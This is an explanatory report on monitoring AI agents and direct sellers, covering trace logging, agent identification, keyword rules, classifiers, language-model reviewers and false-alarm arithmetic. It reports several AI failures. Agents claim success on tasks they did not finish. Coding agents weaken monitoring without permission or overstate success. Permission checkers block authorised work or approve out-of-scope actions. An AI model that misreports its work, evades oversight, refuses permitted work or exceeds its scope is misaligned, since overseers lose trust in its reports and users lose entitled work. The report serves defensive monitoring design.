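Monitoring products are weakest at this point. *The CASE Framework* (2026) rates the monitoring and safeguard tools that companies can buy or adopt on their coverage of four areas. In three of the areas, more than 80% of the tools had at least partial coverage. In the fourth, interactions between agents and how errors spread among them, 14% had at least partial coverage and none had full coverage.

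Each entry also needs to show which agent acted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a lasting identifier for every individual agent, as well as for each type of agent or model. Suppose the supplement company runs 50 copies of its email agent, and one of them still has last year's refund limit. If all 50 write to the log as "email agent", the company can see that an email agent is issuing oversized refunds but not which copy to fix. It would have the same problem if it knew that a post came from one of its distributors but not which one.

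Parts of the record may belong to other companies. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example, a bank's agents check new clients' identities and credit histories, and the data about what those agents did is spread across several organisations that do not share it. Even a simple refund has this problem. The email agent's trace shows that it asked the payment provider for a refund and got the reply "accepted", but not whether the money arrived. To find out, the company has to compare its traces with the payment provider's records.

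### Tracing a complaint back to an agent

An operator that finds a bad message in its own log knows which agent wrote it, but someone outside the company who receives the message may not. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither the affected person nor the model's vendor can trace the agent alone. The affected person sees what the agent did but not the model behind it. The vendor sees every call to the model and the account that paid for it, but not what the agent then did in the outside world.

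Their example is the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its own evaluations. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the link emerged only when the two investigations connected.

Chocron and colleagues propose planting a marker for the agent to read. Suppose an agent keeps sending someone harassing messages. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, replies with a made-up reference code. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code appears in the model vendor's log. The authorised body then gives the vendor the code and a narrow time window, and the vendor searches its log for the matching account. In tests with operators who were not trying to hide, this worked almost every time.

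The method needs an agent that is still reading messages and a vendor that keeps logs and cooperates. It doesn't cover agents that run on the operator's own copy of a model. DSSRC traces posts in a similar way. It has the post and the company has the list of sellers, so they have to work together to identify who posted it. An honest operator can make this tracing unnecessary by having its agent give the company's name and a case number in every message.

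### How much to keep

Logging everything is expensive, and the log can cause harm. The email agent's traces contain customers' addresses and accounts of their illnesses. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a full trace can collect more data about workers and users than a dispute requires, and may still not help the person who was harmed. It distinguishes a trace from evidence that someone can use to challenge what the agent did. For a disputed refund, that evidence would include the version of the rule in force, who approved it and who can reverse the decision. These short entries are probably more useful than another page of the model's reasoning.

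Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to decide early what to log, who may read the logs and how long to keep them. The law sometimes sets a minimum retention period. According to Kovrr (2026), a cyber-risk company, Article 26(6) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. That probably leaves out most customer service agents. Six months may also be too short. A customer who discovers after eight months that the agent gave her dangerous advice will still have the email, but the company may have deleted the trace that explains it.

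Sampling saves money but loses rare events. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) cites Dapper, a Google system from 2010 that kept one trace in 1,024. If a fault occurs 5,000 times, the chance that Dapper keeps at least one example is 1 − (1023/1024)^5000, or about 99%. If an agent wrongly deletes a customer's record once, the chance that Dapper keeps the trace is about 0.1%. To keep such rare events, a company can store every action that changes something, such as a payment or a deletion, and sample only the routine steps. It can sample more freely when choosing which stored traces people will read, because it can return to the others later.

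Storage alone cannot stop a harmful action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* is about automated systems that watch an agent as it works and either halt it or call in a person. It names three factors that make such systems more necessary:

- the stakes, meaning how much damage a failure could do
- reversibility, meaning how easily someone can undo the action
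- affordances, meaning what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering past sessions

The email agent has a fixed set of tools, which lowers the risk. But it sends messages and moves money, and Partnership on AI classes both as irreversible. Its monitor therefore must receive each refund request before it reaches the payment provider, so an overnight log is too late. An overnight log could be enough for an agent that summarises meetings.

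This framework is for setting priorities, and its argument that detection reduces harm draws on older safety-critical industries. Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, which is a good reason to monitor only the actions that need it.

### Where agents are easier to observe

The operator's biggest advantage is that it can count everything its agent does. If the email agent handles 200,000 conversations in a month, the company can pick 1,000 at random and have people read them. If they find 20 violations, the base rate is about 2%, or roughly 4,000 conversations, give or take 1,700. DSSRC cannot do this because nobody has a list of everything that sellers said. The operator can also see what led to each violation, whereas a direct selling company usually has to ask the seller.

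The operator has this advantage only within its own systems. Once a task passes to another company's agent, the operator may know less about the task than DSSRC knows about a public Facebook post, which anyone can read.

It also applies only to agents the company knows about. An employee might connect an agent to the company mailbox through a personal account, to save time, and tell nobody. The company's agent logs would contain nothing about it, just as sales records contain nothing about a seller's second Instagram account. To find that agent, the company would have to search for signs of it from the outside, as compliance departments do with sellers. Those signs might include unfamiliar logins or replies that nobody on the staff remembers writing.

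## Keyword rules, trained classifiers and language models

Once a company has written its rules and collected distributors' posts, it has to check the posts against the rules. Most of this checking uses three methods. A keyword rule flags a post that contains listed words or patterns. A trained classifier is a statistical model that learns from labelled examples to score how likely a post is to break the rules. A language-model reviewer judges the post and usually gives its reasons. The running costs of these methods differ greatly, and the most expensive is not always the best.

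Six invented posts show how the three methods differ. Suppose the company has banned all earnings claims, as FTC staff advise when a company doesn't know what its sellers spend.

| | Post | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I make $6,000 a month from my phone. You can too!" | Violation |
| 2 | "Please don't quit your job for this. I sell candles because I like candles." | Harmless |
| 3 | "New lip colours are here! Joining our team does not guarantee financial freedom." | Harmless |
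| 4 | "Handed in my badge on Friday. Mondays are mine now, thanks to this team." | Violation |
| 5 | "Thank you, team!" above a photo of the seller with a new car | Violation |
| 6 | "Our serum is $40 this month. Message me to order." | Harmless |

### Phrase lists, proximity and exclusions

The simplest keyword rule flags any post that contains an exact phrase from a list. The company might start with four phrases from DSSRC's guidance: "quit your job", "set for life", "financial freedom" and "full-time income". This rule flags posts 2 and 3, which both warn readers not to expect much, and misses all three violations.

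A proximity rule flags text in which two things appear close together. If the company flags any dollar amount within three words of "week", "month" or "year", it catches post 1. It also flags the price of the serum in post 6.

Exclusions remove false alarms like these. The company can ignore a listed phrase when "not" or "don't" appears in the three words before it, which clears posts 2 and 3. It can ignore an amount followed by "this month", which clears post 6. The finished rule flags only post 1, so it raises no false alarms and catches one of the three violations.

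Each exclusion also creates a gap. "Why not quit your job?" now passes, and so does "I made $9,000 this month". The company can close those gaps with more rules, but no practical list will catch post 4, because its words are all ordinary. Adding "handed in my badge" would catch this seller and probably nobody else. In post 5 the claim is in the picture, so a text search can't find it.

Keyword rules cost almost nothing to run, anyone can see why one fired, and staff can add a phrase within minutes of hearing it. They suit violations with a fixed form, such as a call to a tool that deletes records, and an agent's trace contains more of those than a seller's posts do.

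### What keyword lists have missed in finance

Direct selling vendors publish few error rates, so the best evidence on keyword lists comes from finance, where firms have to supervise their staff's messages. Compliance departments there call the lists lexicons.

A-Team Insight's *New White Paper* describes interviews with compliance and technology executives at 16 financial firms. They consistently said that more than 90% of their alerts were false (precision below 10%), and some put the figure as high as 99%. Reviewers and managers spent 40% to 60% of their time on false alerts, and one executive wanted to "delete all lexicons". Saifr, which commissioned the survey, sells AI tools for the same job, so it benefits from complaints about the older tools.

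One of the firms used a language model to cut its alerts from about 900,000 to 16,000, or 1.8% of the original number. The executives estimated that between 1% and 10% of the original alerts were real violations. If the share was above 1.8%, the firm must have discarded some real violations, unless it also merged duplicates.

Regulators have punished firms for the opposite fault, missing too much. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for US brokers, fined Raymond James Financial Services $2 million in 2017. According to FINRA, the firm's lexicon was not reasonably designed to catch misconduct that the firm should have expected from its own history. The firm did not test the list periodically, and its main concern was to reduce false positives. Over nine years, millions of emails went without meaningful review. The exclusions for the six posts carry the same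 risk, because the rule would seem perfect to anyone who checked only for false alarms.

A keyword list can also fail because it is very short. *Your System is Not Enough*, by the surveillance vendor Behavox, describes an older FINRA case in which a firm's compliance chief alternated weekly between reviewing 100 random emails and reviewing whatever a list of 24 terms had flagged. FINRA found the reviews inadequate.

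In the latest case, a firm had both keyword and collection problems. LeapRate's *First Citizens Investor Services Fined by FINRA* (2026) reports a $500,000 fine for leaving more than 3.5 million staff emails unreviewed between March 2019 and May 2026. The emails went unreviewed partly because the firm's search settings were unreasonably narrow. The firm had also excluded internal emails and failed to load new employees' accounts into the system.

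These cases establish that the lists missed things, but not what share they missed.

### How a classifier learns

To train a classifier, people first apply the guide to several thousand posts and label each one as a violation or harmless. Software then calculates a weight for each word and pair of words, which is positive if the term is evidence of a violation and negative if it is evidence against one.

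To score a new post, the software adds the weights of its words to a starting value and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Here is a set of invented weights. Every other word counts as zero.

| Word pair | Weight |
|---|---|
| (starting value) | −2.0 |
| "a month" | +1.5 |
| "you can" | +1.8 |
| "quit your" | +2.2 |
| "financial freedom" | +1.8 |
| "not guarantee" | −2.6 |
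| "this team" | +0.9 |
| "thanks to" | +0.7 |
| "thank you" | +0.2 |
| "to order" | −0.4 |

Post 1 contains "a month" and "you can", so its total is −2.0 + 1.5 + 1.8 = 1.3 and its score is 0.79. Posts 2 to 6 score 0.55, 0.06, 0.40, 0.14 and 0.08. If the company flags every post scoring above 0.5, it catches post 1, wrongly flags post 2 and misses posts 4 and 5.

The scores are more informative than the flags. Post 4 scores 0.40 although it contains no listed phrase, because sellers who credit "this team" are often describing what the business did for them. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 would catch it without flagging any more harmless posts among these six, but among thousands of posts it would flag many more harmless ones.

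Post 2 is a false alarm because the training posts included many boasts about quitting a job and hardly any warnings against it. Labelling more warnings would give "don't quit" a negative weight of its own.

Post 3 gets the right label because stock disclaimers appear mostly in harmless posts, which gives "not guarantee" a large negative weight. This weight is risky. If the seller in post 1 added "We do not guarantee income", the total would fall to −1.3 and the score to 0.21, and the post would pass. FTC staff reject this use of a disclaimer, so the labelled data needs many boasts with disclaimers attached.

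More elaborate classifiers take word order into account or learn from labelled pictures, which could help with post 5. All of them depend on their examples, which become outdated as sellers pick up new phrases, the company launches new products, and DSSRC moves phrases from one list to another. The classifier then becomes less accurate even though nobody has changed it, which engineers call drift. The remedy is to label recent posts regularly, compare the classifier's scores with the new labels, and retrain it when they diverge.

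### What a language model needs in its prompt

A language-model reviewer needs no training on the company's posts. For each post, software assembles a prompt that contains:

- the rule, in the same words that human reviewers use
- past rulings on borderline posts, with reasons
- the post itself, including the picture and any earlier messages that affect its meaning
- the form of the answer, such as a label, the words or image that led to it, and a one-sentence reason

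For post 4, a good answer would be "violation", with the explanation that handing in a badge means leaving a job and that the seller credits the business for it. Nobody can calculate a language model's answers by hand, unlike the classifier's. A current model would probably label all six posts correctly if the company sent it the photo.

| Post | Correct | Finished keyword rule | Classifier | Language model (expected) |
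|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated income | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 2. Negated claim | Clear | Clear | Flag | Clear |
| 3. Disclaimer | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| 4. Implied claim | Flag | Clear | Clear | Flag |
| 5. Photo of a car | Flag | Clear | Clear | Flag |
| 6. Price | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |

The company can also change the rule by editing the prompt, without relabelling thousands of posts. It should still test the new prompt on posts with known labels, because a sentence added to settle one dispute can change the labels on other posts.

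A language model's stated reason for a flag lets a person quickly check whether the quoted words are in the post and whether the rule covers them. But the same model writes both the label and the reason, and it can write a convincing reason for a wrong label. It is best to check the reason before accepting the flag.

Six short posts are too easy a test to reveal a common weakness, flagging an innocent item because of its surroundings. *ReguSim* (2026), a test of language models on financial compliance, includes false alarms in which the sequence of trades contained a suspicious pattern but the order under review was not part of it. Simpler structured checks avoided the mistake in some of these cases. A reviewer of agent traces could make the same mistake if one odd step made it suspicious of every later one.

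### The ASA's alcohol trial

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates advertising in the UK, has tested a language model on a task very similar to monitoring sellers. It collected nearly 6,000 paid online ads that UK consumers saw in early 2025 (*Pulse Report*, 2025). The ads came from social media, search results and display advertising. They promoted alcohol, alcohol-free alternatives or something else linked to alcohol, such as a bar.

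The ASA gave the model the text and images of each ad, along with the full alcohol section of the UK advertising code. The prompt also included examples from past rulings and further principles that the ASA's experts use. The model flagged ads as more likely to break the rules and gave a reason for each flag. It processed thousands of ads in minutes.

Specialists in alcohol advertising then reviewed every flagged ad. They also checked a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many the model had missed. Precision was about 40%, so about six in ten flags were mistaken, and recall was about 65%.

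The 40% figure is generous because it counts every ad that presented a possible breach, and many of those were borderline. After the expert review, the ASA estimated that 96% of the ads for alcoholic drinks very likely complied, 2% very likely did not, and another 2% needed further investigation, each give or take a percentage point. Picking ads at random would find a possible breach in about 1 in 25, so 40% is still a large improvement.

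According to the ASA, the model did very well on the more definite rules and struggled with those that call for context or subjective judgement. Health claims are one of the clearer areas: the model flagged "Gentle on the Waistline" because alcohol ads may not make claims about weight control, and the experts agreed. Another clear rule requires ads for alcohol-free drinks to state the drink's alcoholic strength prominently. About 48% of the alcohol-free ads had possible problems, nearly all because this statement was missing or unclear.

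The harder rules forbid ads from suggesting that alcohol is the key to a good life or to social and sexual success. One ad promised "the night of your life" and showed flying underwear and a cartoon animal. The model flagged the promise, the underwear and the animal's appeal to children. The experts agreed only that the ad needed further investigation. The rules are part of the difficulty, since the experts couldn't settle such cases at a glance either. Two people labelling the same ads would probably have a lower kappa on these rules than on the one about alcoholic strength.

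The ASA illustrates the trial with five mock-ups based on real ads. The experts agreed with the flag or wanted to investigate in all five, so none represents the 60% of flags they rejected. Rejected flags would be the most useful examples for anyone writing a similar prompt, because they show where the model applies a rule too broadly. The ASA plans to use its experts' feedback in future prompts, add more of its published guidance, give more weight to ads that are likely to do harm, group ads from the same campaign and try newer models.

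This trial is probably the best public evidence on how well a language model would judge sellers' posts. Both jobs involve short public messages, often with pictures, and a written code that experts have interpreted many times. But nobody has published the same test on sellers, and models have improved a lot since the trial, so a company should measure its own results. For agents, the trial is evidence about how well a model can check the wording of replies, but not about whether it can tell that an agent has issued the wrong refund.

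### When an agent reports work it hasn't done

A classifier that needs little compute has outperformed language models on a similar problem. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied what he calls false success, where an agent says it has completed a task but the database shows that it hasn't. For example, an airline agent might confirm a $686 refund that does not exist.

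The main data were 9,876 conversations from tau2-bench, a public test in which agents built on eight families of models serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The test identifies failures by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 ended with a message claiming success. In 753, the agent handed the customer over or admitted that it hadn't finished, and 361 were unclear. Advani sorted the closing messages with text patterns, much like the keyword rules above. Human labels for 200 messages matched the pattern-based labels 91.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86.

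Advani then trained a classifier to tell false successes from real ones. It counted words and word pairs, gave more weight to those that were rare across the collection, and combined them with a series of decision trees. He compared it with five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read the conversations and judged whether the agent had completed the task. He tried five prompts, including one with a checklist and one that left out the agent's last message.

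The table compares the classifier with the strongest combination of model and prompt, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the last message. Each method ranked the conversations, and a person would review the top 5%, 10% or 20%.

| Share flagged | Classifier recall | Classifier precision | Language model recall | Language model precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
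| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

Advani reports that the classifier found four to eight times as many false successes for the same amount of human review. It took about 1 millisecond per conversation, while the language model took about 4 seconds. At those speeds, processing 200,000 conversations one after another would take the classifier four minutes and the language model nine days. People still had to check the classifier's flags, because half of them were false at the 10% level.

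The comparison in the table does not seem quite fair. At the 10% level, the language model has higher precision but much lower recall than the classifier. That can't happen if both methods flag the same number of items from the same set, because the one that finds more violations would score higher on both measures. Multiplying the share flagged by the precision and dividing by the recall gives the base rate of violations, which is about 7% for the classifier's conversations and about 45% for the language model's.

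The base rate matters because when 45% of the conversations in a set are false successes, the top 10% can contain at most 22% of them, so even a perfect judge would have had low recall. A rough adjustment to a 7% base rate raises the language model's recall at the 10% level from 13% to about 16%. The classifier's advantage is then about three to seven times instead of four to eight. It remains large because the language model did hardly better than chance, with a precision of 58% compared with about 45% for random picking from the same set.

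The classifier's own figures are probably a little too high as well. Advani also reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.94 when he split the conversations at random, so that the same tasks appeared in training and testing, and 0.83 when the test tasks were new. The recall figures in the table are much more consistent with 0.94 than with 0.83. The best language model scored 0.64.

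The test is also somewhat circular. The text patterns identified false successes by phrases such as "successfully" or "has been", so every false success in the data contains one, and the classifier gives its highest weights to those same phrases. Real successes didn't have to contain them. Advani removed the 30 most telling words and, separately, the whole closing message, and neither change hurt the classifier's performance much. He also ran a second test on coding agents from a benchmark called AppWorld, where the labels came from a database field and the classifier saw only the sequence of tool calls. It scored 0.95. But this test separated false successes from honest failures, and an operator mostly needs to separate them from real successes.

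Even with these reservations, the classifier clearly outperformed the language models, probably for two reasons. First, it had been trained on hundreds of labelled false successes from the same kind of conversation, while the language models received no labelled examples. Second, confident phrasing by the agent raised the language models' ratings of task completion by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had done the work. Giving them the full task specification did not help. All five models are now well behind the best available, so a current model with a few dozen labelled examples in its prompt might do much better.

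The classifier's advantage also depended on being tested on the kind of conversations it was trained on. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67, close to the best language model's score. A simpler version, which added up word weights, recovered to 0.83 after he gave it 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new area, but the version with decision trees got worse. The study also measured drift on agents, with a classifier trained on conversations from 2024 scoring 0.73 on newer ones.

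A company can check a refund against its payment records, so it needs neither method. Advani recommends such direct checks where the stakes are high. A classifier is more useful when the records don't contain the answer, or when checking them for every conversation would take too long.

The two studies' findings are reasonably compatible. The model in the ASA's trial had everything it needed in the ad and the rules, whereas the language models in Advani's study had no access to the database that held the answer, and fluent messages misled them.

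### Filtering before reviewing

Because some methods cost much more to run than others, many organisations combine them in a cascade. A cheap filter checks everything, a more expensive method checks only what the filter passes on, and people review what is left. The ASA, for example, uses machine learning models to pick out relevant or suspicious ads from those its system captures, and experts then review them. The ASA says the system processed more than 60 million ads in 2025, too many for experts to read.

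Filtering first also lowers the share of violations caught, because later stages can't recover anything the filter discards. Suppose a filter has 90% recall and the language model behind it has 65%, as in the alcohol trial. Of 1,000 violations, the filter passes on 900, and the model flags 65% of those, or 585. The cascade catches about 59%, which the company wouldn't see by testing either stage alone. If the human reviewers at the end recognise 90% of the real violations they see, the total falls to 53%.

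This calculation assumes that the two stages make errors independently. They probably don't, because an obscure post like number 4 is hard for any method. If the filter discards only violations that the language model would have missed anyway, the cascade still catches 65%. If it discards only violations that the model would have caught, the cascade catches 55%. A company can measure how much the errors overlap by running both stages on the same labelled set.

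Whether the loss is worth it depends on the savings and on how serious the missed violations are. If 4,000 of a month's 200,000 agent conversations contain violations, a language model with 65% recall that reads everything finds 2,600 of them. If a filter first passes on 90% of the violations and 10% of the harmless conversations, the model reads 23,200 conversations, about an eighth as many, and finds 2,340 violations. The company reads 176,800 fewer conversations and misses 260 more violations. It might accept that for clumsy wording but not for leaked medical details.

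The order of the stages also matters. The *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, describes firms that are adding language processing to their lexicons and exploring AI to filter out false alerts. If the AI receives only what the lexicon has flagged, it can improve precision but not recall. Of the six posts, the finished keyword rule would pass on only post 1, so posts 4 and 5, which the language model was meant to catch, would never reach it.

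An operator can reduce the loss by setting the first filter's cut-off low and accepting a longer queue for the language model. It can also send some items straight to the second stage whatever their score, such as any conversation in which the agent moved money. Or it can run both methods on every item and review anything that either one flags. If the methods had recalls of 90% and 65% and their errors were independent, their combined recall would be 96.5%, but the language model would have to read everything and people would have to review both sets of false alarms. Advani's classifier and language model did catch some different cases, and combining their scores raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855, a small gain for 4 seconds per conversation.

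A cascade can also make compliance look better than it is. The ASA reports finding only five clear breaches in about 140,000 ads it monitored for green claims after rulings against airlines. Compliance may well have been excellent, but if the experts saw only the ads that the filter passed on, five is a minimum, and estimating the real number requires knowing the filter's recall.

Human reviewers at the end of a cascade can miss every violation that reaches them. FINRA (2026) describes a representative of the Chicago broker Great Point Capital who sent customers more than a thousand emails with misleading or exaggerated statements about private investments. According to FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails*, the firm's review system flagged 130 of them. The first stage's recall was therefore at most 13%. Supervisors then marked all 130 as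 "compliant", and the firm did nothing about the representative until a regulator's request led to an internal investigation.

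## The cost of false alarms

The supervisors at Great Point Capital dismissed correct flags. For most reviewers, though, nearly all the flags they see are mistaken. How many of those flags are mistaken depends on both the monitor's accuracy and how rare violations are, and the second factor is easy to forget when buying or building a monitor.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

Precision follows from three other numbers:

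precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. The term br is the share of all items that are violations the monitor flags, and (1 − b)f is the share that are harmless items it flags.

The ASA's alcohol trial had about 65% recall and 40% precision. If 4% of the ads presented a possible breach, then br is 0.04 × 0.65 = 0.026, and the formula gives the false positive rate:

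0.40 = 0.026 / (0.026 + 0.96f), so f ≈ 0.041

The model therefore wrongly flagged about 4.1% of harmless ads. The ASA considers the result a worthwhile use of its experts' time.

Suppose a company runs a monitor with the same recall and false positive rate on a million agent actions, and 1 in 10,000 of them is a violation. The monitor catches 65 of the 100 violations. It also flags about 40,600 of the 999,900 harmless actions, so its precision is about 0.16%. Reviewing every flag at three minutes each would take about 2,030 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

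The table shows the same monitor at four base rates, each time with a million actions.

| Base rate | Violations | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40,000 | 26,000 | 39,000 | 40% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 6,500 | 40,200 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 650 | 40,600 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 65 | 40,600 | 0.16% |

As real violations become rarer, the number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the actions are harmless at every base rate.

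Better recall would not help much. A monitor that caught all 100 violations at the lowest base rate would still have a precision of only 0.25%. To get back to 40% precision with 65 violations caught, the monitor could raise at most about 98 false alarms, a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. That is over 400 times lower than the rate in the alcohol trial. As a rough guide, the false positive rate has to be about as small as the base rate.

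The ratio r/f measures how strongly a flag indicates a violation. In the alcohol trial it was 0.65 / 0.041, or about 16, so the model was about 16 times as likely to flag a violation as a harmless ad. That ratio is high enough when 1 item in 25 is a violation, but far too low when 1 in 10,000 is.

The values of r and f are probably different for agent actions than for ads, although this calculation assumes they are the same. Many agent actions are routine, such as opening a file, and a monitor should clear those more reliably than vodka ads. A company has to measure f on its own agents' actions before it can estimate the size of its queue.

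### How rare violations are in practice

Base rates can be very low. The ASA checked about 140,000 airline ads for green claims and found five clear breaches, or 1 in 28,000. All five came from one advertiser, according to the ASA's *Clearing the air*. Even if the ASA's filter had missed nine out of ten breaches, the base rate would be only 1 in 2,800. A monitor with the alcohol trial's false positive rate would have raised about 5,700 false alarms on those ads.

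OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents produced a similarly low rate of alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of traces of internal coding work over five months. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many because staff were testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level.

These are alerts, not confirmed violations, so they don't give a base rate. They do cap the false positive rate, since the monitor can't have raised more false alarms than alerts. At the moderate level the false positive rate was at most about 1 in 10,000, so a rate that low is achievable. Nobody knows how many violations OpenAI's monitor missed in exchange for so few false alarms. It flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but that is reassuring only about the problems employees noticed.

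Other figures for coding agents look far worse. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions. In the sessions from a public collection, agents severely weakened monitoring or review without permission 1.9% of the time, and severely overstated their success 1.8% of the time. Language models made these judgments, with one applying the definitions and another challenging each severe case, so some of the cases may be false alarms.

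Much of the gap between 2% and 1 in 10,000 could come from whether violations are counted per session or per action. If every session has 200 actions and 2% of sessions contain exactly one violation, then 1 in 10,000 actions is a violation. The rate also depends on how "severe" is defined. A company should check the unit and the definition before comparing its own base rate with a published one.

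The company can also raise the base rate by leaving out items that cannot break the rule before the monitor starts. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) describes an ASA study of 362,000 ads by UK travel agents. Only 319 made an environmental claim, and 213 of those probably broke the rules. Likely violations made up about 1 in 1,700 of all the ads but two in three of the ads with a claim. Experts who read only those 319 ads would have little trouble with false alarms.

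Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works on the same principle. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read files skip the automatic check. Edits inside the project folder also skip it, and the user can review and undo those edits later. To enforce a rule on refunds, the supplement company could check only the actions that issue them.

### Who pays for a false alarm

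False alarms first waste reviewers' time and delay their review of real violations. In the example with a million actions, about one flag in 626 is real. A reviewer who checks 20 flags an hour will find a real one about every 31 hours. If the company can spare 150 hours, its reviewers will check 3,000 flags and find about five violations. The other 60 will stay in the queue, and the company will have records showing that the monitor flagged them and nobody reviewed them.

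False accusations harm sellers. Direct selling companies rarely publish how often they make them, so the best available evidence comes from online advertising, where platforms suspend advertisers who break their rules. Google suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025 and cut incorrect suspensions by 80%, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*.

Google doesn't publish the number of incorrect suspensions, so the 80% cut is hard to judge. Part of it could reflect fewer suspensions overall. EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* puts the 2024 total at 39.2 million, which means that suspensions of all kinds fell by 36% in 2025. An 80% cut in incorrect suspensions would therefore imply that the share of suspensions that were wrong fell by about two-thirds. But if 5% of the suspensions in 2024 were wrong, Google would still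 have wrongly suspended about 390,000 accounts in 2025.

Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* credits the company's Gemini models and says they understand an advertiser's intent better than its earlier keyword-based systems did. That is consistent with the weakness of keyword lists in finance. But Google's *We've significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions* also mentions clearer policies and better review and appeal processes, so the models may be only part of the reason.

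Google also reduced the harm from each mistake by resolving 99% of appeals within 24 hours. According to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report*, appeals had previously taken days or weeks, and businesses had no active campaigns while they waited. A seller whose company suspends her by mistake similarly loses sales, and perhaps the commission on her team's sales.

Customers are worse off when a false alarm stops their agent. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. These are language-model reviewers that approve or block an agent's action before it runs. The 128 main tasks involved work such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and users often didn't specify exactly which jobs or files the agent could touch.

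| | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 37% | 54% |
| Codex | 10% | 93% |
| Qwen Code | 31% | 80% |

For these three checkers, r/f was about 0.6 to 1.3, so a block was almost no evidence that the action was out of scope, although the samples were small (24 to 84 out-of-scope actions per product). On a different set of tasks, the same checkers blocked only 12%, 0.7% and 13% of authorised actions, which shows how much the false positive rate depends on the tasks.

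The main cause was missing rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a restriction that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs, such as that the user wanted only their own files deleted. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the restrictions, the checkers blocked 2% to 3% of authorised actions and missed 8% to 26% of out-of-scope ones, which raised their r/f to roughly 25 or more. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so this is the best case, but it suggests that a company with too many false alarms should check its rules before it buys a better model.

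Yang and colleagues also tried a stronger model in Claude Code's checker. Judged only by misses, which fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, the stronger model was the better choice. But it had refused all 197 requests for a second, more careful judgement, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Even a low false positive rate adds up over a long task. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. If each action carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one false block in 200 checked actions is 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%. Anthropic therefore doesn't end the task when the checker blocks something. The agent gets the reason and tries another way, and the system calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A false alarm then usually leads to only one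 retry. This works less well for refunds, because no other action can replace paying a customer the $40 they are owed.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on one piece of Anthropic's evidence that its checker is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce that figure if each session had about 26 checked actions.

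### When a flag is worth reading

The cost of false alarms has to be weighed against the harm that reviewers prevent. Suppose an item has a probability p of being a violation, the violation would cause harm H, and looking at the item costs c. If nobody looks, the expected loss is p × H. If somebody looks and prevents the harm, the company pays c. Looking is therefore worthwhile when:

p × H > c, or equivalently p > c / H

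Three minutes of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour costs $2. The thresholds for three invented violations are very different:

| Violation | Harm | Review when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong refund | $100 | 2% |
| A false disease claim | $2,000 | 0.1% |
| Leaked medical details | $20,000 | 0.01% |

At a precision of 0.16%, the company spends about $1,250 on reviewing for each violation it finds. That is far too much for a violation involving refunds, but well worth it for a leak of medical details. Low precision can therefore be acceptable, and a company can't say what precision it needs until it has roughly estimated the cost of the harm.

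H should include only the harm that a review can still prevent, so it is close to zero if the payment has already gone through. If reviewers recognise only half of the real violations they see, the threshold doubles. If the customer has to wait during the review, c should also include the cost of the delay.

The company should also apply the rule to each item rather than to the average, because some of the 40,600 false alarms will have looked much more suspicious than others. Reviewers can start with the items where p × H is highest and stop when it falls below $2. This requires scores that behave like probabilities, so that about 2% of the items with a score of 0.02 are violations. Classifier scores often don't, especially if the training data contained a much higher proportion of violations than the live data, so the company may have to correct them using labelled examples.

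Microsoft has argued for a similar rule. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. An uncertain action has a p well above zero, and a high-impact action has a large H.

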